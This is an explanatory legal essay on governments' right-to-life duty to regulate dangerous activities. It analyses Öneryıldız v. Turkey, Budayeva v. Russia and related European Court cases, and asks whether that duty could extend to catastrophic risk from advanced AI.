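# Governments' right-to-life duties to regulate dangerous activities, and whether they extend to catastrophic AI risk

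## What the right to life requires of governments

The right to life, a human right under international law, places two duties on governments. They must not kill people without lawful justification, and they must take reasonable steps to protect people from deadly dangers created by others, such as violent criminals, careless hospitals and badly run factories. Lawyers call the second duty a positive obligation because it requires the state to act to secure a right, not merely to avoid violating it. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights applied this obligation to dangerous industrial activities in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*. A newer and unsettled question is whether it extends to catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes deaths on a very large scale through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

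### The two treaties

The older of the two main treaties is the European Convention on Human Rights, formally the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950). Article 2 begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." It then bans intentional killing, with an exception for the death penalty. A further paragraph excuses deaths that result from force "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from violence, make a lawful arrest or put down a riot.

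The other treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is open to states worldwide. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in December 1966, and it came into force in March 1976. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Right to life* (2013) reproduces Article 6, which begins: "Every human being has the inherent right to life ..."

States can suspend some rights in an emergency, but not these two, although the Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. Neither text mentions factories, pollution, inspectors or technology. The law on these subjects comes from interpretation, so it depends largely on who interprets the texts and how far their interpretations bind governments.

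### The Court and the Committee

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, interprets the Convention. It has one judge for each member state. A person, group or non-governmental organisation claiming to be the victim of a violation can apply to it, but only after trying every domestic remedy. Three judges can decide a case if well-established case law already covers it. Harder cases go to a Chamber of seven judges.

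The Grand Chamber, which has seventeen judges, sits above the Chambers. A Chamber can pass it a case that raises a serious question of interpretation. After a Chamber's judgment, a party also has three months to request a rehearing by the Grand Chamber. A panel of five judges grants these requests only in exceptional cases. A first case on AI regulation would be an obvious candidate for either route.

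Article 46 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to abide by the Court's final judgment in any case to which they are parties. The Committee of Ministers, a body of the member governments, supervises compliance and can refer a state that refuses to comply back to the Court by a two-thirds vote. A judgment against Turkey formally binds only Turkey, but the Court builds each judgment on earlier ones, so another government with the same gap in its laws can expect to lose the same argument. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), prepared by the Court's registry, summarizes these judgments but does not bind the judges.

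The Covenant has a body of independent experts, the UN Human Rights Committee, instead of its own court. The Committee issues "views", which are its decisions on individual complaints, and "general comments", which set out how it reads the Covenant as a whole. General Comment 36, adopted in 2018, covers the right to life. Individuals can complain only about states that have joined a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol, as most parties to the Covenant have.

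The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No 33* (2008) says that the Committee is not, as such, a judicial body, but describes its views as "an authoritative determination" by the body that the Covenant charges with interpreting it. The same document records that some governments have rejected the Committee's views in whole or in part, or tried to reopen the case. According to the CCPR Centre's *Yearbook 2023*, that year the Committee graded how states had followed up 14 of its decisions, most often as "not satisfactory".

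Other courts give weight to the Committee's views but do not always follow them. In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), a case that Guinea brought against the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice said it was not obliged to follow the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant but should give it "great weight". In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), it departed from the interpretation of the UN committee on racial discrimination. National courts also vary in their approach. Kanetake's *Giving due consideration* describes a duty on domestic courts to consider the findings of UN committees. Courts keep their discretion under this duty, which might require them to give effect to the findings only in limited circumstances.

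The Covenant still binds every state that has joined it, but a government has some legal basis for disputing the Committee's interpretation of it.

### From not killing to protecting

Both treaties explicitly state a duty not to take life, but the duty to protect it has to be inferred, starting from the words "protected by law". If the drafters had wanted only to stop governments from killing people, the separate promise of legal protection would add very little to the bans on intentional and arbitrary killing. Law protects people largely from one another. A state whose officials never harmed anyone, but which had no law against murder and no rules for handling explosives, would not be protecting the right to life by law in any ordinary sense.

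The European Court of Human Rights reads Article 2 of the European Convention as containing a general obligation to protect life by law as well as a prohibition on taking it, and insists on interpreting it so that its safeguards are "practical and effective". The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* bases the duty to protect life on the phrase "protected by law" and on the general promise in Article 2 of the Covenant to "ensure" rights as well as respect them. Article 1 of the Convention similarly requires states to "secure" rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. Jurisdiction here means the link that makes a state answerable for a person's rights, usually the person's presence on its territory.

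The duty to protect life is weaker than the duty not to take it. A state whose police shoot someone has to show that the force was absolutely necessary, while a state accused of failing to protect someone is judged on what it could reasonably have done. In *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), a law-enforcement officer had died in a planned operation, and the Court found that the authorities had made mistakes in planning and carrying it out. It still held that Bulgaria had met its duty to protect the officer, because it had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk. The Court has also held many times that Article 2 does not guarantee absolute safety in every activity where life may be at stake.

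### Three duties and one chemical plant

If a private company keeps tanks of chlorine two hundred metres from a primary school, the state's duty to protect the children has three parts.

The framework duty requires states to have laws, institutions and supervision that protect the public from threats to life in general. For the chlorine plant, this would mean a licensing system, rules on how to store chlorine and how close to a school, and an inspectorate with enough staff to visit the plant and enough power to shut it down. The state owes all this before anyone suspects a fault in a particular tank. In its hospital cases, the European Court of Human Rights has held that the duty to regulate includes making the rules work, through supervision and enforcement. It has also held that a defect in the rules is not a breach by itself, and that the complainant must show it worked to the patient's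 detriment. If the same reasoning applies to industry, parents would have to connect a missing regulation to the danger their children faced.

If an inspector reports a badly corroded valve on one of the tanks, the operational duty arises. This duty requires the authorities to take specific protective steps, such as emptying the tank or moving the children, once they know or ought to know of a particular danger to life. A country with model legislation and an unread inspection report may have satisfied the framework duty but broken this one. The test includes what the authorities ought to know because officials could otherwise protect themselves by never looking. The Court developed it in cases about policing, beginning with *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). It judges the authorities on what was known at the time, without hindsight, and a reasonable measure does not become a violation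 because it failed. If the authorities order prompt repairs and the valve bursts anyway, they may well have done what the Convention required. But the duty also includes assessing the risk properly, so a state can fall short before it has chosen any measure.

If the valve bursts and children die, the state must establish the facts and hold those responsible to account. Lawyers call this investigative duty the procedural limb of the right to life. The Court considers whether the investigation was independent, adequate and prompt, and whether the families could take part. Under the Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 31* (2004), a failure to investigate can be a separate breach of the Covenant, whether or not the state also failed to prevent the harm. *Durdaj and Others v. Albania* (2023), a real case similar to the invented one, concerned the investigation and criminal proceedings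 that followed a fatal explosion at a weapons-decommissioning facility.

### Why the state answers for a private company's plant

Even though the company leaked the gas, the government can be responsible under human rights law for its own omissions, such as failing to refuse a licence or inspect the plant. The European Court of Human Rights has accordingly applied the duty to protect life to "any activity, whether public or not". But the state has not breached that duty if its rules and controls were sufficient and a death resulted from one person's negligence or an unlucky chain of events. So if a night-shift manager at the plant disabled an alarm in defiance of a well-enforced rule, the families would have a case against the company in the national courts, but probably none against the government for failing to prevent the leak.

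The Human Rights Committee similarly considers that a state can violate the Covenant by permitting private actors to cause harm, or by failing to exercise due diligence to prevent, punish, investigate or redress that harm. Due diligence means taking reasonable care to prevent harm by others. Whether a state has met this standard depends on its conduct, not on the result alone.

A state can violate the right to life by failing to deal with serious private wrongdoing, even when that wrongdoing is criminal. *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* concerned the dumping, burying and burning of waste on private land, often by organised criminal groups, in the part of Campania known as the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"). The illegal trade had existed there for more than thirty years, according to Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025). The European Court of Human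 Rights unanimously found that Italy had violated the right to life because it had failed to deal with the problem, even though Italian officials had not dumped the waste themselves. The Court told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up an independent monitoring mechanism and create a public information platform (*Judgment concerning Italy*, 2025).

These duties bind every branch and level of the state. The Human Rights Committee does not let a government excuse itself by blaming another branch, so a minister could not defend the missing chlorine law by explaining that parliament had voted it down. A federal government could not blame its provinces either. The Committee also rejects domestic political or economic considerations as a justification for failing to give effect to the Covenant. This is demanding where the missing protection is a statute, though the Committee tempers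 it elsewhere by requiring only reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens.

The company owes the children nothing under either treaty, because only states made the promises in them. Under Article 34 of the Council of Europe treaty, an individual can complain to the Court only of a violation by a member state, so an application against a chemical company would be inadmissible. The Human Rights Committee likewise writes that the Covenant's obligations have no "direct horizontal effect", meaning that one private party cannot hold another to them under international law. Lane (2018), in *The Horizontal Effect of International Human Rights Law in Practice*, reviewed the general comments and decisions of several UN committees up to August 2017 and found very little evidence of direct obligations on private actors. The committees sometimes treated a private body as a public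 one, but only where it was sufficiently state-like in its nature and actions. An AI developer would probably not qualify on commercial size alone.

The company still has legal obligations, which come from the national laws on crime, negligence and industrial safety that the framework duty requires the state to have.

### The question for advanced AI

If the chemical company were instead one that trains frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a complaint under these treaties would again be against a government, over missing or weak regulation. Such a complaint would also be new. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 2* page lists cases its registry considers notable, and none of the fifty most recent, from June 2021 to 24 November 2026, is about AI. A complainant would have to argue by analogy from industrial accidents, natural disasters and pollution.

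Most of the weight would fall on the framework duty. The operational duty needs a particular danger that the authorities know or ought to know about, and the investigative duty arises only after deaths or life-threatening events. To establish that a government had breached its duty by failing to regulate advanced AI, a complainant would have to show:

- that developing it is a dangerous activity, one that by its nature can put lives at risk and so calls for rules fitted to it;
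- that the threat to life is real enough and, at least before the European Court, near enough to count, and that the government knew or ought to have known of it despite the disagreement among experts;
- that the laws and supervision in place fell short of what the government could reasonably have been expected to provide;
- that the complainant is personally affected, and is someone whose rights that particular state has to protect.

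## Öneryıldız v. Turkey and the duty to regulate dangerous activities

*Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is a Grand Chamber judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. The Court repeated the principles from this judgment in its later judgments on reservoirs, asbestos and toxic waste, and any complaint about a newer technology would have to start from them.

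### The tip and the warning

The tip opened in the early 1970s on a 35-hectare slope above a valley. Four districts used it, under the authority of Istanbul City Council. The nearest built-up area was then about 3.5 kilometres away, but over the next two decades people built homes around the tip without permission, and the area grew into the slums of Ümraniye. Maşallah Öneryıldız, a former village guard from south-eastern Turkey, built a house there in 1988 and lived in it with twelve close relatives.

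On 14 March 1991 Turkey published new regulations on solid waste. They banned tips within 1,000 metres of housing and required each site to have a fence and drains to collect methane and other gases. A few weeks later Ümraniye District Council, which was preparing to sue the city council and the three other districts, asked a local court to appoint experts to check whether the tip complied with the regulations.

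The three experts reported on 7 May 1991. They found homes fifty metres from the mountain of refuse, with no wall or fence in between. Decomposing waste produces methane, which can explode when it makes up between 5 and 15 per cent of the air, and the site had no system for collecting or burning the gas. The experts wrote that nothing at the site could prevent an explosion, and added, "May God preserve us, as the damage could be very substantial".

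The other four councils had the report by 27 May. Three of them, including the city council, asked the court to set it aside because the experts had worked without their knowledge, but they never filed the fuller arguments they had promised and the case lapsed. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the authorities to bring the tip into line with the regulations, but the city council resisted. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip temporarily. The city council opposed that too, accusing Ümraniye of having done nothing to decontaminate the site. The city was by then planning modern replacement sites, due for completion in 1993. Ümraniye later gave notice that it would allow no more dumping from 15 May 1993.

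The methane exploded at about 11 a.m. on 28 April 1993. Refuse slid down the slope and buried some ten homes, and 39 people died. The dead included Öneryıldız's wife, another partner and seven of his children. "We knew it and were expecting it," Ümraniye's council told the press a month later.

The public prosecutor asked three professors of civil engineering to apportion responsibility, and they divided it into eighths.

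| Share | Responsible | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2/8 | Istanbul City Council | Did not fix technical problems that dated from the tip's opening, or offer the districts another site |
| 2/8 | Ümraniye District Council | Left the 1,000-metre buffer zone out of its development plan and did nothing to stop illegal building |
| 2/8 | The residents | Endangered their families by settling beside a mountain of waste |
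| 1/8 | Ministry of the Environment | Did not monitor the tip effectively |
| 1/8 | The national government | Encouraged such settlements by repeatedly granting amnesties and property titles |

Public bodies therefore bore three quarters of the responsibility, divided among so many of them that each could blame the others, as the mayors did at their trial. Istanbul's mayor also argued that nobody had renovated any of Turkey's 2,000 other tips.

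### Which activities the duty covers

Before the European Court of Human Rights, Turkey mainly argued that the right to life did not apply to this kind of accident. If it did, the government's lawyers said, merely living near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory could give rise to a violation.

The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It held that the duty to protect life applies to any activity, public or private, in which life may be at stake, and all the more to industrial activities, which are dangerous by nature. The harmfulness of the activity, the uncertainty of the risk and whether anyone acted deliberately were relevant only to whether the state had done enough, not to whether Article 2 applied. This answers the airport argument fairly well. The state's duty covers people who live near an airport, but the state breaches it only by doing less than it should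 have about the danger.

The Court drew on Council of Europe standards for the term "dangerous activity", including a 1993 treaty on liability for environmental damage that classed running a permanent waste site as dangerous. Only nine states had signed that treaty, and a related one on environmental crime had not yet come into force, but the Court relied on both as evidence of where European standards were heading. This approach would be useful to anyone arguing about a new technology, since treaties on new subjects tend to start with few members.

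The tip was a public facility, so the Court did not need the words "whether public or not" to decide the case. It later applied them in judgments on private industry.

### What the rules must contain

The Court called the framework duty the state's primary one. For a dangerous activity, the rules must fit its particular features, especially the level of risk to human life. They must:

- govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity;
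- compel everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect people whom its inherent risks might endanger;
- respect the public's right to information about the danger;
- include procedures, suited to the technical side of the activity, for finding shortcomings in the process and mistakes by those responsible at different levels.

A licence issued on opening day does not satisfy this list, because several items concern what happens afterwards. The tip's history shows why procedures for finding faults matter. The only thorough check on the methane happened because Ümraniye council wanted evidence for a lawsuit against its neighbours. Without that dispute, experts might never have inspected the tip.

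Turkey could not show that anyone had given the residents enough information to judge the risk of living where they did. The Court added that a warning would not have been enough without more practical measures. On this reasoning, a law that only required operators to publish their risks would be open to challenge, at least where more could be done about those risks.

A government might, in certain circumstances, fulfil its obligations in practice without the relevant legislation. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), a case about employees who had worked with asbestos at a state-run shipyard, according to a guide to environmental cases by the Court's registry (2025). Malta could not rely on this, because its legislation was inadequate and apparently unenforced, the masks it had given the workers did not protect them properly, and it had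 not given them the information they needed to assess the danger.

### Why Turkey's rules did not save it

Turkey had rules, including specific ones on gas. The Court therefore asked whether the law was open to criticism and whether the authorities had complied with it. It first examined what the authorities knew.

The government argued that the 1991 report was disputed and that no Turkish court had ever treated it as evidence. The European Court of Human Rights thought the councils' challenge looked more like a conflict over powers or a delaying tactic, and every later inquiry had confirmed what the experts said. Even without the report, the departments in charge of the tip must have known about the methane, because there were regulations about it. A rule requiring gas drains is good evidence that a state knows about both the danger and the remedy, so the regulations counted against Turkey.

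The Court concluded that authorities at several levels knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip. They had to take whatever preventive steps were necessary and sufficient, especially because they had set up the site and authorised its operation.

Turkey also argued that Öneryıldız had chosen to live there illegally, citing *Chapman v. the United Kingdom* (2001), in which a woman had made her home on land without planning permission. The Court pointed out that the British authorities had taken action against Mrs Chapman, whereas the Turkish authorities had not considered demolishing the Öneryıldız house, though they could have done so at any time in five years. They had also collected council tax from the slum's inhabitants and charged them for public services, and successive amnesties had encouraged such settlements to grow. These facts made it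 hard for the government to blame the victims.

The Court still takes a strict view of dangers that officials have tolerated. *Zayets v. Ukraine*, decided on 2 July 2026, concerned a ten-year-old boy killed by a train near Irpin railway station. According to Matrix Law's *Ukraine Found to Have Breached Right to Life in Zayets v Ukraine*, the Court found a violation because the authorities had not taken reasonable measures at an unofficial pedestrian crossing that residents had used for many years.

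In *Öneryıldız* the Court found that the regulatory framework was defective. The tip had opened and kept running in breach of technical standards, and no coherent system of supervision required those responsible to protect the public or the various authorities to work together. The Court also found that officials had not done everything within their power to protect residents from immediate and known risks. Turkey had therefore breached both the framework duty and the operational duty, although the Court considered them together. On causation, it was enough for the Court that the failures had "undoubtedly played a part" in the events leading to the accident.

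The Court did not analyse the two duties separately, which left a gap in its reasoning. Turkey had argued that a state is free to deal with problems through general policy when there is no immediate danger. The Court did not have to decide whether this was right, because it found that the danger at Ümraniye was immediate. It described the framework duty without requiring an immediate danger. Still, *Öneryıldız* is not a clear precedent for finding a violation based on weak regulation alone, with no particular danger that the authorities should have noticed. A complaint about advanced AI would most likely be a case of this kind.

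### Cost and discretion

The government also argued that the Court was asking for the impossible. The tip had operated for more than twenty years. Moving it overnight, rebuilding a whole settlement and removing thousands of people from their homes would have been inhumane and expensive, and such projects needed years of planning. Istanbul had already commissioned new sites. The government argued that the choice of the best policy for the slums belonged to elected authorities.

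The Court accepted much of this. In difficult social and technical fields, states have a wide margin of appreciation, meaning latitude in choosing how to meet their obligations, and the margin is wider still for natural hazards. Judges must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden and must take account of the choices authorities have to make about priorities and resources.

But the Court had in mind a gas-extraction system, a much smaller measure than those the government described. Such a system generally consists of perforated ducts drilled into the waste or drains buried in it, with suction pipes, ventilation and a filter, and it can be fitted while a tip stays open. The Court did not estimate the cost, but held that installing the system in time could have been effective without diverting an excessive share of the state's resources. Turkish regulations already required such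 a system and it was general practice in the field, so the Court was not imposing a policy of its own. The system would also have served the residents better than the humanitarian concern the government gave as its reason for not moving them.

The argument works because Öneryıldız needed to show only that the authorities had the power to take a recognised and affordable precaution, had been told it was needed, and did not take it. He did not have to show what the best policy for Istanbul's waste would have been, or even that gas drains would certainly have saved his family. The same argument would be much harder to make about a technology for which engineers disagree on what the equivalent precaution is.

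### Investigating the deaths

The investigative duty does not always require a state to prosecute anyone for unintentional deaths. The Court had held in *Calvelli and Ciglio v. Italy* (2002), a case about a doctor's negligence at a birth, that a civil claim for damages or disciplinary proceedings may be enough.

The Court set a stricter requirement for dangerous activities under public responsibility. The authorities are often the only ones who know enough to work out what went wrong, and a family cannot easily sue over an explosion when the local council holds the records. The state must therefore begin an independent and impartial investigation without waiting for a complaint. Investigators must act with "exemplary diligence and promptness", find out how the accident happened and where the regulatory system failed, and identify the officials involved at each stage. The process must be able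 to lead to criminal penalties if the findings justify them.

The Court held that a state may violate the right to life if it does not charge or prosecute officials whose negligence goes beyond "an error of judgment or carelessness", whatever compensation the families can claim. Negligence goes this far when officials fully realise the likely consequences, have the power to act, and still fail to take the measures needed to avert the danger. The families have no right to a conviction or a particular sentence. But the trial as well as the investigation must meet the requirements of the right to life, and national courts must not be willing to let life-endangering offences go unpunished.

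Turkey's investigation began well. Police interviewed survivors on the day of the explosion, the Ministry of the Interior ordered an inquiry the next day, and a public prosecutor went to the site the day after that. The official inquiries ended within three months. The European Court of Human Rights praised their promptness and accepted that they had identified those responsible.

The prosecutor believed that two offences applied, negligence in public duties, which carried three months to a year in prison, and negligent homicide, which carried four to ten years if more than one person died. But under a 1914 law, a provincial administrative council decided whether to prosecute civil servants. The council dropped the case against the ministry and the national government and sent only the two mayors for trial, solely for negligence in their duties. The Court said that it could not see the reasons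 for this and that the government had never tried to explain them.

In April 1996 the Istanbul Criminal Court convicted both mayors. The judges compared them to a person who shoots into a crowd and then denies intending to kill. They nevertheless imposed the minimum sentence of three months, converted it into a fine and suspended the fine. The penalties came to 610,000 Turkish lira, then about €9.70.

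The Strasbourg judges called these fines "derisory", but they objected mainly to the charge, which was negligence in public duties. That offence had nothing to do with endangering life, so the trial court never decided whether the mayors were responsible for any of the deaths. A conviction on that basis did little to deter other officials from ignoring warnings of danger.

A Turkish administrative court had awarded Öneryıldız and his surviving sons the equivalent of about €2,285 after proceedings that took almost five years, but the authorities never paid. The Grand Chamber treated that award as irrelevant to the duty to investigate and found, by fifteen votes to two, a separate violation of the right to an effective remedy. It ordered Turkey to pay Öneryıldız €45,250 and $2,000, and each of his three sons €33,750.

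### The objection that the Court was retrying the case

All seventeen judges agreed that Turkey had failed to prevent the deaths, and sixteen found that it had also breached its investigative duty. The dissenter, Judge Türmen, had made a similar objection when a Chamber first decided the case in 2002. Türmen and Maruste (2002), in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Türmen and Maruste*, accepted that both mayors knew or ought to have known of the danger and had negligently failed to act. But they argued that a Turkish court had examined the facts, chosen the offence and convicted the defendants, and a higher court had upheld the result. They wrote that finding a violation because the Turkish judges had applied one article of the criminal code rather than another was "a clear example of the Court acting as a court of fourth instance", meaning a further court of appeal.

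Türmen developed the point in 2004. He questioned how the verdict could violate the Convention when the majority had found nothing wrong with the investigation it was based on. He also saw no real difference between the mayors and the doctor in *Calvelli and Ciglio*, who had known that a birth was high-risk but had not attended it. In that case, Italy had not needed a criminal conviction to comply with the Convention.

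The majority replied that individual guilt and the choice of charge were matters for national courts. Its own task was to check whether those courts had given the case the careful scrutiny that the right to life requires, so that the law kept its deterrent effect. The distinction is a fine one, because the Court declined to say which charge was correct and then found a violation largely because the charge Turkey used left out the deaths. The facts strengthen the majority's position. The prosecutor had thought homicide applicable, and an administrative body whose independence the Court had questioned in earlier cases had narrowed the charge. Nobody in Turkey had given reasons for that choice, so the Court had no reasoned national decision to defer to. The comparison with the doctor also leaves out the majority's reason for treating dangerous activities differently, which was about who holds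 the evidence.

Later practice supports a modest reading of the rule. *Durdaj and Others v. Albania* concerned a 2008 explosion at a weapons-decommissioning facility that killed 26 people and injured more than 300. None of the final convictions was for homicide, but the European Court of Human Rights was satisfied with those of the main defendants because they referred specifically to deaths and injuries, and the defendants had spent between six and a half and ten years in prison. The Court still found against Albania, because the applicants had no procedural rights in the criminal trial and a case against the former defence minister was still pending after more than fourteen years. A state therefore seems free to choose the label for the offence as long as the proceedings deal with the deaths.

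The Court also does not find against the state in every death linked to industry. In *Smaltini v. Italy* (2015) a woman with leukaemia blamed emissions from the steelworks in Taranto. Prosecutors dropped the case for lack of a causal link, relying on health reports and an epidemiological survey that showed no higher rate of leukaemia there than elsewhere in the country. The Court held that they had investigated carefully enough. In *Brincat* it decided that authorities need not investigate on their own initiative unless it is apparent that only they know how someone died. After an accident at a private AI developer, the company would probably hold most of the evidence, so a government could rely on this exception by saying that it had no special knowledge of the facts, even though the victims would be no better placed to obtain them.

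A country can take many years to change how it holds its officials to account. The Committee of Ministers' *Case of Öneryıldız against Turkey* (2022) closed the supervision of the judgment eighteen years after the Court delivered it. The Committee noted that it was still examining, in another group of cases, the failure to hold Turkish officials fully accountable for fatal accidents.

### Activities the Court has recognised as dangerous

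The European Court of Human Rights also applies Article 2 to people who survive an accident if an activity that is dangerous by nature put their lives at real and imminent risk, or if their injuries were seriously life-threatening.

The registry's environmental guide lists the activities recognised so far. Two of its examples, toxic emissions from an Italian fertiliser factory and British nuclear tests on Christmas Island in the late 1950s, are older than *Öneryıldız*. The tests led to *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998), brought by a woman who had developed leukaemia as a child and whose father had been a serviceman at the tests. Although nuclear tests are dangerous, the Court found that the state had not breached its duty, because on the information available to the authorities at the time it could not say that they should have warned her parents.

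*Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012) applied the duty to running a reservoir. Its operators had released water during heavy rain in August 2001 and flooded part of a city. Russia, like Turkey, had suitable rules but did not apply them. These rules restricted building houses in flood-prone zones. The authorities had also let the river channel become too obstructed to carry an urgent release of water, and had not set up an emergency warning system. The Court again found no coherent system of supervision.

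The Court also applied the duty to work with asbestos in *Brincat*, where it found a violation of the right to life only for a worker who had died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. His colleagues had no life-threatening condition, so the Court considered their complaints under the right to private and family life. In *Laterza and D'Errico v. Italy* (2025), it treated exposure to toxic substances at a private metalworking company in the same way as at a public one. The duty also covered the weapons plant in *Durdaj* and the production of solid rocket fuel in *Mučibabić v. Serbia* (2016). The fuel was produced in secret under the auspices of the state's intelligence service, so secrecy evidently does not exempt an activity from the duty.

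The duty also covers illegal activities. *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned criminal waste dumping in Campania, where the state had no operator to license or activity to authorise. The European Court of Human Rights still called the dumping and burying of hazardous waste inherently dangerous, and adapted the state's obligations to these circumstances. Italy should have mapped the contamination, studied its effects on health, acted against the dumping and told residents about the risks they faced. The Court left the choice of measures to the government but examined how quickly and systematically it had responded.

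The broadest addition to the list is climate change. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Grand Chamber placed complaints about a state's failure to combat it in the same category, relying on the UN expert panel's finding that warming increases deaths from heat. The danger in that case comes from countless ordinary activities rather than one site. Still, all the activities on the list threaten life through something physical, such as an explosive, a toxic substance, radiation, floodwater or heat. The guide gives no general definition of the category, so anyone arguing by analogy has only these examples to work from.

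## Budayeva v. Russia and the limits on what can be demanded

In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights applied the principles of *Öneryıldız* to a natural hazard, mudslides in a Russian mountain town. It also set out the limits on what judges can ask of a state. These limits matter when a government accepts that it had to protect people from a danger but disputes how much it had to do.

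### The warnings at Tyrnauz

Tyrnauz is a town of about 25,000 people near Mount Elbrus in the Caucasus. Mudslides came down two of the rivers that run through it almost every year, usually in summer or early autumn. From 1965 the town relied on a structure that collected the mud. In early 1999 the local authorities added a concrete dam upstream, 160 metres long and 38 metres high, and on 20 August that year a mudslide wrecked it.

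Ten days later the Mountain Institute, the state agency that monitored high-altitude weather hazards, wrote to the region's president. It asked for money to survey the damage and set up radio posts on the upper river to warn residents. In January 2000 its acting director wrote to the regional prime minister that rebuilding the dam did not look financially or technically feasible, and that avoiding casualties would require observers to watch the river day and night from 15 June to 15 September. The institute offered to pay and equip the observers, and requested 100,000 roubles (about €4,000 at the exchange rate the Court used elsewhere in the judgment) for supplies and transport.

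In March the head of the district administration warned the prime minister of record losses and probable casualties. On 7 July, at the regional disaster-relief ministry, the institute's staff repeated their request for the posts, but nobody set them up.

Mud reached the town at about 11 p.m. on 18 July 2000. Police in cars with loudspeakers told people to leave, but only after the mud had arrived. By morning the mud level had dropped and the electricity was back on, and families went home. The government later said these families had broken an evacuation order. The residents said they had seen no barriers and heard of no order, and one witness said police had told her people were allowed back into their flats.

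At 1 p.m. a stronger mudslide destroyed what was left of the dam, swept the wreckage into the town and brought down part of a nine-storey block of flats. Vladimir Budayev, who had stayed behind to help his wife's parents escape, died in the collapse. The official death toll was eight, but the applicants said another nineteen people were missing.

Russian courts rejected the survivors' claims for damages. One court noted that the dam was designed for a flow of 500 cubic metres per second but the actual flow had been 2,000, and concluded that nobody could have predicted or stopped the mudslide. The government told the European Court of Human Rights that it was an act of God.

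### What the Court will not demand

Before turning to these facts, the European Court of Human Rights set out how it decides whether a state has done enough:

- The choice of practical measures is in principle for the government, within its margin of appreciation.
- A state that fails to apply one measure required by its own law may still fulfil its duty by other means.
- As in *Öneryıldız*, judges must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden.
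- The Court looks at whether the authorities complied with domestic law, how they made their decisions (including what investigations and studies they carried out) and how complex the issue was, especially where different Convention interests conflict.
- The extent of the duty depends on where the threat comes from and how far the authorities can reduce it.

For natural hazards, the circumstances must also point to an imminent and clearly identifiable hazard, especially a recurring one in an area developed for people to live in or use. Tyrnauz easily met this condition because it was well known which rivers were dangerous and in which months. Residents of a town that had never had a mudslide would have had a much weaker case.

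Under these principles, breaking a domestic safety rule does not automatically violate the Convention, and following the rules does not always satisfy it. A government's records also matter, because officials who can show that they commissioned studies and compared the options can defend a fairly modest programme, while officials who ignored their own experts will struggle to defend any programme.

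Some of this latitude comes from cases about much less serious harm. For the wide margin in "difficult social and technical spheres", the Court cited *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), which concerned night flights at Heathrow and nearby residents' sleep. It justified relying on *Hatton* by saying that, for dangerous activities, the duties to protect life and private life largely overlap. One objection is that a state should have less freedom when people may die than when they may lose sleep. The Court partly accepted this later in the judgment, writing that the right to life requires authorities to do "everything within the authorities' power" in disaster relief, whereas the duty to protect property extends only to what is reasonable. Taken literally, that phrase conflicts with the rule against disproportionate burdens. The two are consistent only if a measure that would take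 too much from other public needs does not count as within the authorities' power.

### Why Russia lost

The government's best argument was that the mudslide had been exceptionally strong. The Court replied that what mattered was the state of the defences. The warnings showed that a mudslide of any size could devastate the town while the dam and the collector were in disrepair, and the authorities had known this for almost a year.

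The Court then found no reason for the authorities' failure to act. The district's finance department reported that it had received no money for restoration after the 1999 mudslide. The government did not explain this, or why nobody had set up the observation posts. Without observers in the mountains, officials could not tell when the mud would come or how long it would last, so they could not warn residents in advance or evacuate them effectively.

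The observation posts were the strongest part of the applicants' case. They cost little, and the institute had run them before. Its director told a newspaper that when a mudslide destroyed more than thirty houses in the town centre in 1977, nobody was hurt only because the institute's specialists had given a timely warning. By the summer of 2001, the authorities had observers in place before the mudslide season began.

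The Court is less convincing when it criticises Russia for failing to repair the defences. It held that there was "no ambiguity" about the work needed, although the institute itself had doubted that the dam could be rebuilt. A district official had also told a local newspaper that 1.2 million roubles had been spent on clearing the mud channel. But Russia would probably have lost the case over the observation posts alone.

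Because states can choose their own means, the Court looked beyond the measures the applicants had proposed. It asked the government for its regulations, land-planning policies and other safety measures for Tyrnauz, but the government's reply covered only the dam and the collector. The Court concluded that the authorities, in exercising their discretion, "ended up by taking no measures at all" before the day of the disaster.

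This is why the wide margin of appreciation did not help Russia. The margin protects a government's choice between measures, and Russia could not show that it had made such a choice. If the prime minister had considered the request for 100,000 roubles and refused it in order to keep a hospital open, the judges would have had a decision to review. *Budayeva* does not settle how far they would have deferred to that decision.

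The government also pointed out that it had allocated money for new defences in 2001, after the disaster, and the Court took this as support for the argument that Russia could and should have acted earlier. That inference seems a little harsh, since governments often find money after a disaster that they could not justify spending before it. American courts generally exclude evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging such repairs. In this case, though, the inference only added to the evidence of written requests that officials had received before anyone died.

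Russia had also breached its duty to investigate. The prosecutor established that Budayev died because a building collapsed, but did not examine whether officials had neglected the defences. The civil courts then expected survivors to show how much of the damage negligence had caused and how much was inevitable, but refused to call witnesses or obtain an expert opinion.

### Natural hazards and dangers people create

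In paragraph 135 of the judgment, the Court held that the rule against disproportionate burdens carries even more weight for emergency relief after a meteorological event than for dangerous activities "of a man-made nature". The only reason it gave was that weather is beyond human control.

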